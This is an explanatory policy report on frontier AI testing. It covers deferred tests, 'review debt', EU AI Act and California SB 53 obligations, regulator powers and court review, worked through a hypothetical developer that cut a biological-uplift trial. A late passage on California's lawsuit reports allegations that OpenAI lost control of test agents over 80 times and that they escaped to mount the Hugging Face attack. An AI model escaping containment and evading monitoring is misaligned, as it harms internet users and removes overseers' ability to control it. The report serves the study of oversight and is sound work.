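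But every veto belongs to an OpenAI employee. The guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that existing work on safety cases for frontier AI falls short of what other safety-critical industries expect. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

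By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had gone further by introducing safety cases and requiring a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. An outside reviewer can now ask for a specific document at each stage. The report does not show how often a review has held a model back, apart from well-known cases such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

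OpenAI's leaders have also suggested industry-wide thresholds that a company's models could cross only after the company proves its safeguards are adequate. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, and in OpenAI's case comes from internal code that outsiders can't check. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. A reviewer could treat such a threshold as a reason to look more closely, but not as good evidence that a model is on the safe side of it.

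### When a test can wait

A developer that defers a test lets people use the model before it has the result. That can be acceptable if five conditions hold:

- Few people can use the model in the meantime, or they can use it only for things the test does not concern.
- The developer would notice the harm soon enough to act.
- It can really withdraw the model, and withdrawal would stop most of the damage.
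- The test has a fixed date.
- The developer has written down what it will do if the result is bad, and what it will do if the test is late.

The two-period example explains the first three. Limiting use reduces harm in the first period, and hosting loses its value if the developer can't detect harm or can't respond to it. Detection is often the weakest of the three when a danger is slow to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a side effect that appears only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology.

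A reviewer should want evidence that a developer's power to withdraw a model works. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat an untested power to stop as merely a claim. They want companies to show that they have used or tested it under independent observation, or admit that they haven't. OpenAI can cite a model it withdrew from its own staff. A developer that has never withdrawn a model could practise by cutting off access for customers in one region for an hour.

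The last two conditions guard against a deferred test that never happens or whose results change nothing. If the developer is publishing the weights, no deferral can satisfy all five conditions, so any test that could change the decision to publish has to be run before publication.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

American drug regulators have long experience with deferred tests. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually do better.

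In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of the 278 applications that the FDA had approved in this way. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Late trials were a minority, and many patients got a useful drug years earlier than they otherwise would have. But once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to quickly finish a trial that might end those sales.

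When a product is approved before a test is finished, a bad result may not end the approval quickly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023, after the manufacturer contested the decision. The FDA had the legal power to withdraw the drug throughout, but the process was slow.

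A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. An AI developer could apply the same rule to a trial it wants to defer. The trial is much less likely to be delayed further if the developer has recruited the volunteers and booked the staff before releasing the model.

The comparison with early drug approval is generous to AI developers. Drug companies test their products on people before early approval, but the example developer had not tested its model with any novices, and the model could harm people who never used it. A deferred AI test therefore needs a shorter deadline and a firmer consequence than the drug industry has had.

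### Review debt

A series of deferrals leaves a developer permanently behind, even though each one can look reasonable by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new generation of models before it has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one.

Suppose the example developer releases a new model every 40 days and always defers the human trial until 90 days after release. The trial of the first model is due on day 90 and that of the second on day 130. When the developer releases its third model on day 80, it has neither result. When it releases the fourth on day 120, it has the first model's result but not the second's or third's. It will make every later release decision with two trials outstanding, even if every trial is on time.

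Forty days isn't an unusually short gap. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so a test of the first model deferred for 90 days would still have been outstanding when the second launched. Review debt also removes the usual excuse for skipping a test, which is that an earlier model passed it, because the earlier model may not have been given that test yet.

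To make the debt visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for each model generation. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. They deliberately set no ideal ratio between the two, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The time between the first sign of a problem and someone understanding it is also worth recording, as the months between May and July in the OpenAI incident illustrate.

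A completion rule, published in advance, would stop a developer from taking its next major step until it had finished the work listed in the rule. The example developer's rule could be that it won't release another model until it has the results of the last human trial. Its releases would then be at least 90 days apart, unless it ran its trials sooner.

Developers would have an incentive to start the training clock late or write a rule that is easy to meet, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks and check whether the developer has met the rule. They accept that a rule binding only the first company to adopt it would put that company at a disadvantage, so they ask for publication first and binding agreements later. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works, but a reviewer can already ask a developer for a list of its overdue and outstanding tests, which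 should take an afternoon to produce.

### The example developer's 90 days

| Condition | What the developer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exposure | Let anyone sign up | Fails |
| Detectable harm | Has shown no way to tell whether a novice is making progress towards a weapon | Fails |
| Power to withdraw | Can switch off the service, but can't take back what users have learned | Partly meets it |
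| Fixed date | Set the trial for day 90 | Meets it |
| Stated consequence | Did not write down what a bad result would change | Fails |

Detection is the hardest problem to fix. The developer could monitor for suspicious questions, but someone who got useful instructions in the first week would continue without the service, and the developer might see no sign of harm for months. Because the developer is so unlikely to detect harm, being able to switch off the model is a much weaker safeguard than it told its testing team.

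Limiting the number of users would therefore have to provide most of the protection. If one user in 100,000 wants to make a biological weapon, a service with a million users would have about ten such people. A service with 1,000 users would have a 1% chance of including even one, before any vetting.

The date, 90 days after release, meets the condition but is hard to defend. The 32 days the developer cut had included time for the trial, so if it had started the trial at release, it could have had a result around day 32. The developer needs to explain the other 58 days. With a million users, 90 days is 90 million user-days of exposure. With 1,000 users and a trial completed by day 32, exposure would be 32,000 user-days, about 2,800 times less.

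The developer might commit in writing to block detailed biological questions within a day if novices with the model complete clearly more steps than those without it, or if there is no result by day 32. It would also have to define "clearly more" before the trial. The deadline matters as much as the threshold, because without it the developer could keep the unrestricted service going by postponing the trial again.

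## What a regulator can require

On day 10, the example developer was free to stop testing unless a law required it to continue. Where such a law exists, a regulator can set rules on testing before the decision. While the developer is deciding, the regulator can ask for more tests or hold back the release. After the release, it can run its own tests, order changes and impose penalties.

A regulator's request for more tests does the most good before launch, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet. But the regulator has to know by then that tests were cut, and under most current laws it finds out at launch or later.

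Suppose the example developer offers its model in both Europe and California and is large enough for the laws of both to apply.

### How much testing the European Union expects

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Developers must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms these models could cause.

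The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in much more detail how a developer can meet this duty. The Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months, according to the Future of Life Institute. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories to its safety chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Meta declined to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

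Signatories to the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests, such as poor elicitation. The Code mentions trials with human participants as one possible method but does not require them. The example developer could therefore defer its trial only if its other evidence, with a margin for error, showed that the biological risk was acceptable, which its 60 failed automated runs do not.

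Under the Code, testers also need enough time to design or adapt a test, fix faults, run it and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as an example of what is appropriate for most dangers and methods. The example developer spent ten days on testing and saved 32, but would have needed only 18 more to reach this figure.

The 20 days are only an example, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a familiar automated test that its staff had already built. A shorter period would be much harder to defend for a new kind of test, and a developer could not use arguments for shortening a test to justify skipping it.

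Signatories must also provide enough computing power for repeat runs, enough staff, and engineers to fix software faults that make a model look less capable than it is. They must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. A signatory that stopped at 60 runs because it was using its chips for other work would therefore have trouble using the shortage as an excuse.

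The standard is closest to one of reasonableness, but it is stricter than a comparison with competitors. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best available methods, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't justify testing for ten days just by showing that all its competitors do the same.

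### Outside testers and similar models

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate time and access. All the outside testing periods in the earlier table are shorter than 20 business days, and the longest is three weeks, or about 15 business days. A regulator would have good reason to ask why three or eight days were enough. The short periods do not prove that anyone broke the Code, which is newer than some of those releases and allows shorter periods where appropriate.

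A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations, one of which is that it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A developer that began looking on the day of its rival's launch would struggle to show that it searched early. A signatory that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

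The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different route to harm or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

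This test is sensible but has two gaps. First, a reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, a model excused from outside testing can apparently still complete the rest of the assessment and become the reference for the next one, so small, permitted increases could add up from one model to the next.

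The other gap is that, if the reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the tests it left out. A developer that releases a model every 40 days could launch four more models in that period.

### What happens at launch and afterwards

By the day of release, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report gives the reasons for releasing the model, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided. It also includes the test results and describes the time and other resources the testers had.

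If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, but it needs to cover only the reasons for the release and any major changes in the risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore read the example developer's explanation three weeks before learning that the developer had done only 60 runs. With a million users, that would be 21 million user-days of exposure.

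The full report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the scoring program had wrongly marked three of the 60 runs as failures, five random samples would have only about a 23% chance of including any of them. Reading all 60 transcripts takes little work, so the AI Office should ask for all of them.

The Commission can then use a series of powers:

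| Power | What it allows | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Ask for documents and information | To check compliance with the Act |
| Article 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Request safeguards, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | Where necessary; for safeguards against a systemic risk, after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern |
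| Article 101 | Impose a fine | If the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Before asking for access, the AI Office can question the developer about its internal testing in what the European Commission's *Article 92* calls a structured dialogue. Neither this article nor the European Commission's *Article 93* expressly lets the office order a developer to run a particular test, but the office can run the missing test itself. It can also accept a developer's offer of safeguards and make them binding. The example developer could offer to admit only vetted customers until the human trial was complete. If it broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

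The European Commission can demand much more access than most outside testers get. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights and everything that the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the testers were doing, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test. Unlike nearly all the outside reviews described earlier, these tests do not depend on the developer's consent.

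The Commission's powers take time to use, however. Suppose the developer needs two weeks to supply documents and the Commission's experts then test the model for 20 business days. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Even with no gaps between steps, that takes nine weeks, and a real case would take much longer.

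The same regulation therefore includes a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of a breach (one that looks likely at first sight). A missing test could itself be the apparent breach, so the Commission would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. It would still have to show urgency, which would be easier for a biological danger and a service open to anyone than for a small trial with vetted customers. A developer might also argue in court that this power goes further than the Act, because Article 93 provides only for requests.

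These rules took effect in August 2026, so nobody can yet say how readily the Commission will use them.

### Whether the fine is large enough

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, refusing access, giving misleading information and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission normally has five years to impose it. The example developer would struggle to deny negligence, because its decision memo records that the trial was missing.

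The cheaper version of the delay would have cost the developer $160 million. The largest possible fine, three per cent of annual turnover, exceeds that only for a company with a turnover of more than about $5.3 billion. For a smaller company, paying the fine would cost less than finishing the tests. The threat of losing the European market, even for a few weeks, is probably a stronger deterrent.

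### California's duty to keep your own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, as Kodama and Chen explain. The law sets no minimum number of days or test runs.

This is the "own rules" standard with a penalty added. The example developer promised only some biological testing, so cutting the human trial probably would not break the law. It would have if the developer had promised to run that trial before release. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, and a dispute over wording, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, could decide whether a developer pays a penalty.

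A developer can also change its promises. The statute requires it to review its framework at least once a year, and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose the example developer had promised a human trial, then removed the promise on day 9 and released the model on day 10. It might not have to publish the change until about four weeks after launch. California could argue that the published version remained binding until then, but the wording is open to dispute. Requiring developers to publish a change before it takes effect would prevent this.

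When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework. This prohibition does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

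The exception applies to the developer's statements and does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. If the example developer wrote that it had "completed" its biological testing, a court could ask whether that was an honest and reasonable description of 60 runs out of 300. If the framework required all 300, a sincere belief that 60 were enough would not be a defence under this exception.

SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. A developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries could reveal a danger months before release. But they describe assessments the developer has made, so they may contain little about any it skipped.

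The penalty is small compared with the cost of waiting. If delay costs $5 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than the cost of five hours' delay, and it would take 160 such penalties to match the cost of the full 32 days. Even so, a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and help people who later sue the company.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach, in which California lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that government can use to check their claims and write better laws. The report describes SB 53 as a first step and says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. It also lists the level of detail in frameworks among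 the state's early choices that will shape its oversight for years. For cut tests, this may be the most important of those choices.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but say it requires more detailed frameworks and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The extra detail may help reviewers more than the faster reporting, because a missing test is obvious when the framework lists the tests.

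Illinois has followed with SB 315, which adds audits, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An auditor will catch a cut only if they see the original test plan and the log. An auditor who compares the log with a vague framework would probably pass the example developer.

### Federal agreements without legal force

The US federal government relies mainly on cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so a developer does not break the law by giving CAISI only three days with a model, or no access at all.

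The Associated Press reported that in September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This accord too is voluntary and has no legal force, so if the example developer had signed it, a reviewer could point to a broken promise but could not ask for a penalty under it.

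The government has nevertheless stopped releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing them "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a developer can't know how much testing would satisfy the government, so careful testing would offer little protection against being blocked. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the government treats companies alike.

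### A proposal for a federal regulator

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a statute to replace this arrangement. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write their own frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

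Each framework would have to explain how the developer tests for five kinds of danger, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and why those methods are sufficient. It would also have to state which test results require a response. This would address the weakness in SB 53, because the regulator could reject a framework that promised only "biological testing".

Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI wants both model tests and inspections of the company. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, while inspections can show that the developer never ran a test. A standing inspection team, like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks, might have learned of the example developer's cut before launch.

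The proposal also includes an emergency power to halt development, internal use or release. Only senior officials named in the statute could use it. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during a fast-tracked review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

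These limits make the power hard to abuse, but also unsuitable for most cases where a test was cut. On day 10 the government would have had 60 failed runs and no human trial, so it would have lacked the evidence to show that harm was imminent. The less a developer tested, the harder it would be to justify an emergency order. The EU's interim measures suit missing tests better, because the failure to test can itself be the breach.

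ARI expects the emergency power to be needed rarely, because frameworks would already state when development or release must stop. For example, if the government and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they had resolved the dispute. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the proposal sets no time limit for resolving such disputes, so an examiner with a weak objection could hold up a harmless model for weeks. A short deadline for a reasoned decision, with an appeal, would reduce that risk.

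The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Following the federal rules would not protect a developer from being sued, and states could still set stricter ones. The scheme remains a proposal, and many details, including the size of the penalties, would depend on the final statute.

### Too few examiners

A regulator needs staff to use any of these powers. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about 78 person-days and covered a single danger. If a regulator supervised ten developers, each releasing a model every 40 days, it would have about 91 releases a year to review. Reviewing each at the same depth would take about 7,100 person-days, or 32 people working 220 days a year. The Code names four dangers that every signatory must assess, so covering them all would take about 130 people, most of whom would need skills that AI companies also want.

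ARI thinks government can keep enough deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer and danger continuously. ARI would let accredited private firms do some of the checking once enough of them exist. The EU can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible because many qualified testers have worked for the companies, but it could leave few people to choose from.

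A regulator could also choose which releases to review at random. Reviewing one in five in full would take about 26 people, and developers wouldn't know in advance which ones would be picked. But to deter a developer with only a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be five times what the developer gained by cutting the test. If cutting the test avoided the $160 million delay, the penalty would have to be $800 million. The EU's 3% limit allows a fine that large only for companies with a turnover above roughly $27 billion. Random checks would therefore work best alongside the power to restrict a model, and the regulator should always review the releases with the most serious gaps.

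### Relying on the company's own information

Regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the EU's system, because the AI Office can't judge whether a developer is meeting its obligations without reliable information. Fines for misleading answers help only if somebody discovers the deception.

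A test that was never run is especially easy to miss because it leaves no results to inspect. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give the AI Office evidence of them on request. The AI Office should use this power to ask for every version of the test plan, including those from before the rival's launch. Requiring developers to file the plan before testing began would be better still. They could change it later, but the regulator would see each change when it happened.

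Employees are another source. SB 53 protects staff in California who assess or manage these risks from retaliation for reporting to the state's Attorney General. They must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. A member of the example developer's testing team could use either route after the company refused the request for more time. But a regulator can't count on such reports, because people who value their jobs often stay quiet even when the law protects them.

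### Regulators who grow close to the industry

A regulator may come to see things as the companies do, a problem known as capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials may need the companies' expertise, hope to work for them later, or have worked for them before. The field is also small. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with experience of frontier AI would be incompetent.

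ARI suggests rotating examiners between companies and restricting job moves between examiners and the developers they examine. Developers would pay private examiners through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. But in the early stages, each developer would still choose its own private examiner, which gives examiners a reason to please the developer. The government would examine the same developer alongside them, and a marked difference between the two sets of findings would lead to a closer look.

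A regulator could also help by publishing the reasons for its decisions. If it accepted ten days of testing from one company but demanded 20 business days from another, outsiders could then ask why.

### Testing periods that go out of date

A fixed minimum testing period is easy to check but can become outdated. If software gets faster at running and scoring tests, 20 business days may be longer than a routine automated test needs. Other tests may need more time as models improve. Anthropic's protein experiment gave a model 24 hours for a single attempt, and a trial with novices can take weeks however fast the computers are. A developer could also spend 15 of its 20 days waiting and still claim to have met the requirement.

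The Code partly avoids this problem by giving its 20 days as an example and basing the duty on the work testers have to do. But a developer in a hurry can argue that its case is an exception. ARI would have the regulator review its standards on a fixed cycle. Technical rules could be relaxed as safety science improved, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below the level set in the previous cycle. That would stop companies from gradually weakening the rules, although it could be hard to agree whether a new test preserves the same margin as an old one.

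Unlike a flexible duty, a minimum testing period also reduces the pressure developers feel when a rival launches. If every developer in a market must test for at least 20 business days, the others know the rival had to wait as well. The drug approvals described earlier bunched just before the regulators' deadline for a decision. A minimum works the other way, because a developer that stops testing early can't launch any sooner.

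The best arrangement would keep 20 business days as the default and list the work that must be finished, such as reading the transcripts and completing any test that has no substitute. A developer could stop sooner if it sent the regulator its reasons before release, and the regulator could ask for more time when a test was new. The example developer would then have had to explain in writing on day 10 why the human trial could be put off, and the regulator could still have told it to wait for the result.

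## What a court can decide, and how that differs from a regulator's review

If a regulator ordered the example developer to wait for its human trial, the developer could ask a court to overturn the order. If the regulator let the release go ahead, someone worried about biological weapons might try to challenge that decision. In both cases, the court would be judging the regulator's decision. If someone sued the developer instead, the court would decide whether the developer had broken the law or owed anyone compensation.

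### When an American court checks a regulator

The main American test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a Supreme Court decision from June 1983. A federal agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be sure the rule would make anyone safer. The Court ruled against the agency, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency may act when the facts are uncertain, but it has to examine the relevant data and give "a satisfactory explanation" for its choice.

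If a regulator had approved the example release, a court applying this test would check whether the regulator had noticed that no novices had tried the model, and its reasons for deciding anyway. The court would not decide whether 60 failed runs were enough. If the regulator's reasons ignored the missing human trial, the court would probably overturn the approval. The regulator's lawyers could not save the approval by offering better reasons later, because the court judges the reasons the regulator gave when it acted.

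Earlier the same month, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Court had upheld a decision that an agency made under acknowledged uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, although nobody had yet built a permanent store for it. The Court noted that the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A regulator that openly explains why it can decide without a particular AI test would have a good chance of being upheld too.

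Later cases give agencies more discretion. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court held that agencies have no general duty to carry out their own studies. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry oil. A lower court had found that the environmental study did not adequately cover the drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what such studies should cover. It added that gaps in a study do not require a court to overturn an approval unless there is reason to think a fuller study might have changed the agency's decision. This resembles the value-of-information test, since an omission counts only if it could have affected the decision. The case was about environmental studies, so a court might not apply it to AI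 testing in the same way.

Judges defer much less to agencies on what the law means. They used to generally accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If a statute required "adequate testing" before release, a judge would now decide what "adequate" means, unless Congress had left the definition to the agency. She would probably still defer to the agency's technical view of whether 60 test runs met that standard.

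This assumes that an agency made the decision and gave reasons. If an agency had blocked releases on the unspecified criteria that ARI describes, a developer would have a strong case under *State Farm*. If the President had given the order himself, the developer would need a different legal argument, because the statute behind the *State Farm* test does not cover the President.

### When the regulator does nothing

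In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections because the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The FDA refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, since the agency has limited staff and knows best where to use it. The presumption does not hold if a statute tells the agency when it must act.

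Even a formal approval can be hard to challenge, because a person who sues in federal court must show that the decision injures them. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors to the FDA's looser rules for an abortion drug because the rules had not injured them. Someone who feared that the example model might help a stranger build a weapon would face the same obstacle.

A developer can more easily go to court when a regulator blocks its release, because it can point to losses of $5 million a day. The regulator is therefore much more likely to be sued for stopping a release than for allowing one, which gives it a reason to allow doubtful releases. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring a published decision whenever a developer omits a test that has no substitute, and by specifying who may challenge that decision.

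### The European and English tests

The European Union's courts ask whether an institution made a manifest, or obvious, error. The leading case on scientific uncertainty is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), from 2002. The EU had banned an antibiotic used in animal feed, fearing that bacteria would become resistant to it and spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had not thought the evidence justified a ban, but the court upheld it. The court held that institutions may act before scientists have proved a danger, but not on a purely hypothetical one. They must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, and if they depart from expert advice, they need scientific reasons of comparable quality.

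Under this test, the Commission could restrict the example release without proof that the model helps novices. It would still need more than the absence of a trial, such as results showing that similar models had helped novices. The court has more power over fines, which the AI Act lets it cancel, reduce or increase.

English judges traditionally ask whether a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. The test comes from a 1947 case in which the court upheld the town of Wednesbury's ban on children in its cinemas on Sundays. A later case, *Tameside* (1976), deals more directly with missing evidence. Under it, a court asks whether the decision-maker asked itself the right question and took reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. A regulator that never asked about novices would probably lose, but one that asked, got a partial answer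 and thought it sufficient would usually win. For now an English court would rarely have such a decision to review, because the UK AI Security Institute does not license models.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His claims are still allegations. No court had ruled on them when he filed, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

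In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead with testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. He says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

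The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. Even without SB 53, breaching an internal policy can become a legal problem if the company tells the public it follows that policy, because the statement may be deceptive. The example developer's test plan was private, so abandoning it would not deceive anyone, but describing the model as "fully tested" might.

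The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that harms a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance applies. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew to be hazardous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment over the marketing of opioids.

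In the lead paint case, the companies' knowledge of the hazard was central, so whether a warning was "ignored or missed" could matter a great deal. A company that ignores a warning knows about the danger, while one that misses it may only have been careless. Dated messages from OpenAI's engineers would help to show which happened.

California wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 in total, but a court may count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302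 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per communication.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. This was a press statement, not a legal defence, so OpenAI may argue something else in court. Anthropic did find similar incidents in its own records, but a failing that is common in an industry can still be negligent, as the case of the tugboat owners without radios showed.

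The case is about tests that OpenAI allegedly ran without proper containment, not tests it left out, so a ruling would have little direct bearing on a release like the example. It could still show how a court treats a company that carries on despite its own evidence that its safeguards are weak.

### Lawsuits over the testing of GPT-4o

Bereaved families have brought the legal claims closest to the example release. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. PPC Land reports their allegation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google's Gemini launch, which compressed months of planned safety evaluation into seven days. The earlier deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the complaint as quoted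 by the Los Angeles Times (2025). Tech Policy Press also reports an allegation that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for failures.

Other families have made the same claim about GPT-4o, for example in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Repetition doesn't make the claim stronger, since several of the complaints draw on the same *Washington Post* article. OpenAI maintains that it did not cut corners. In its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, it denied causing Adam's death, blamed misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

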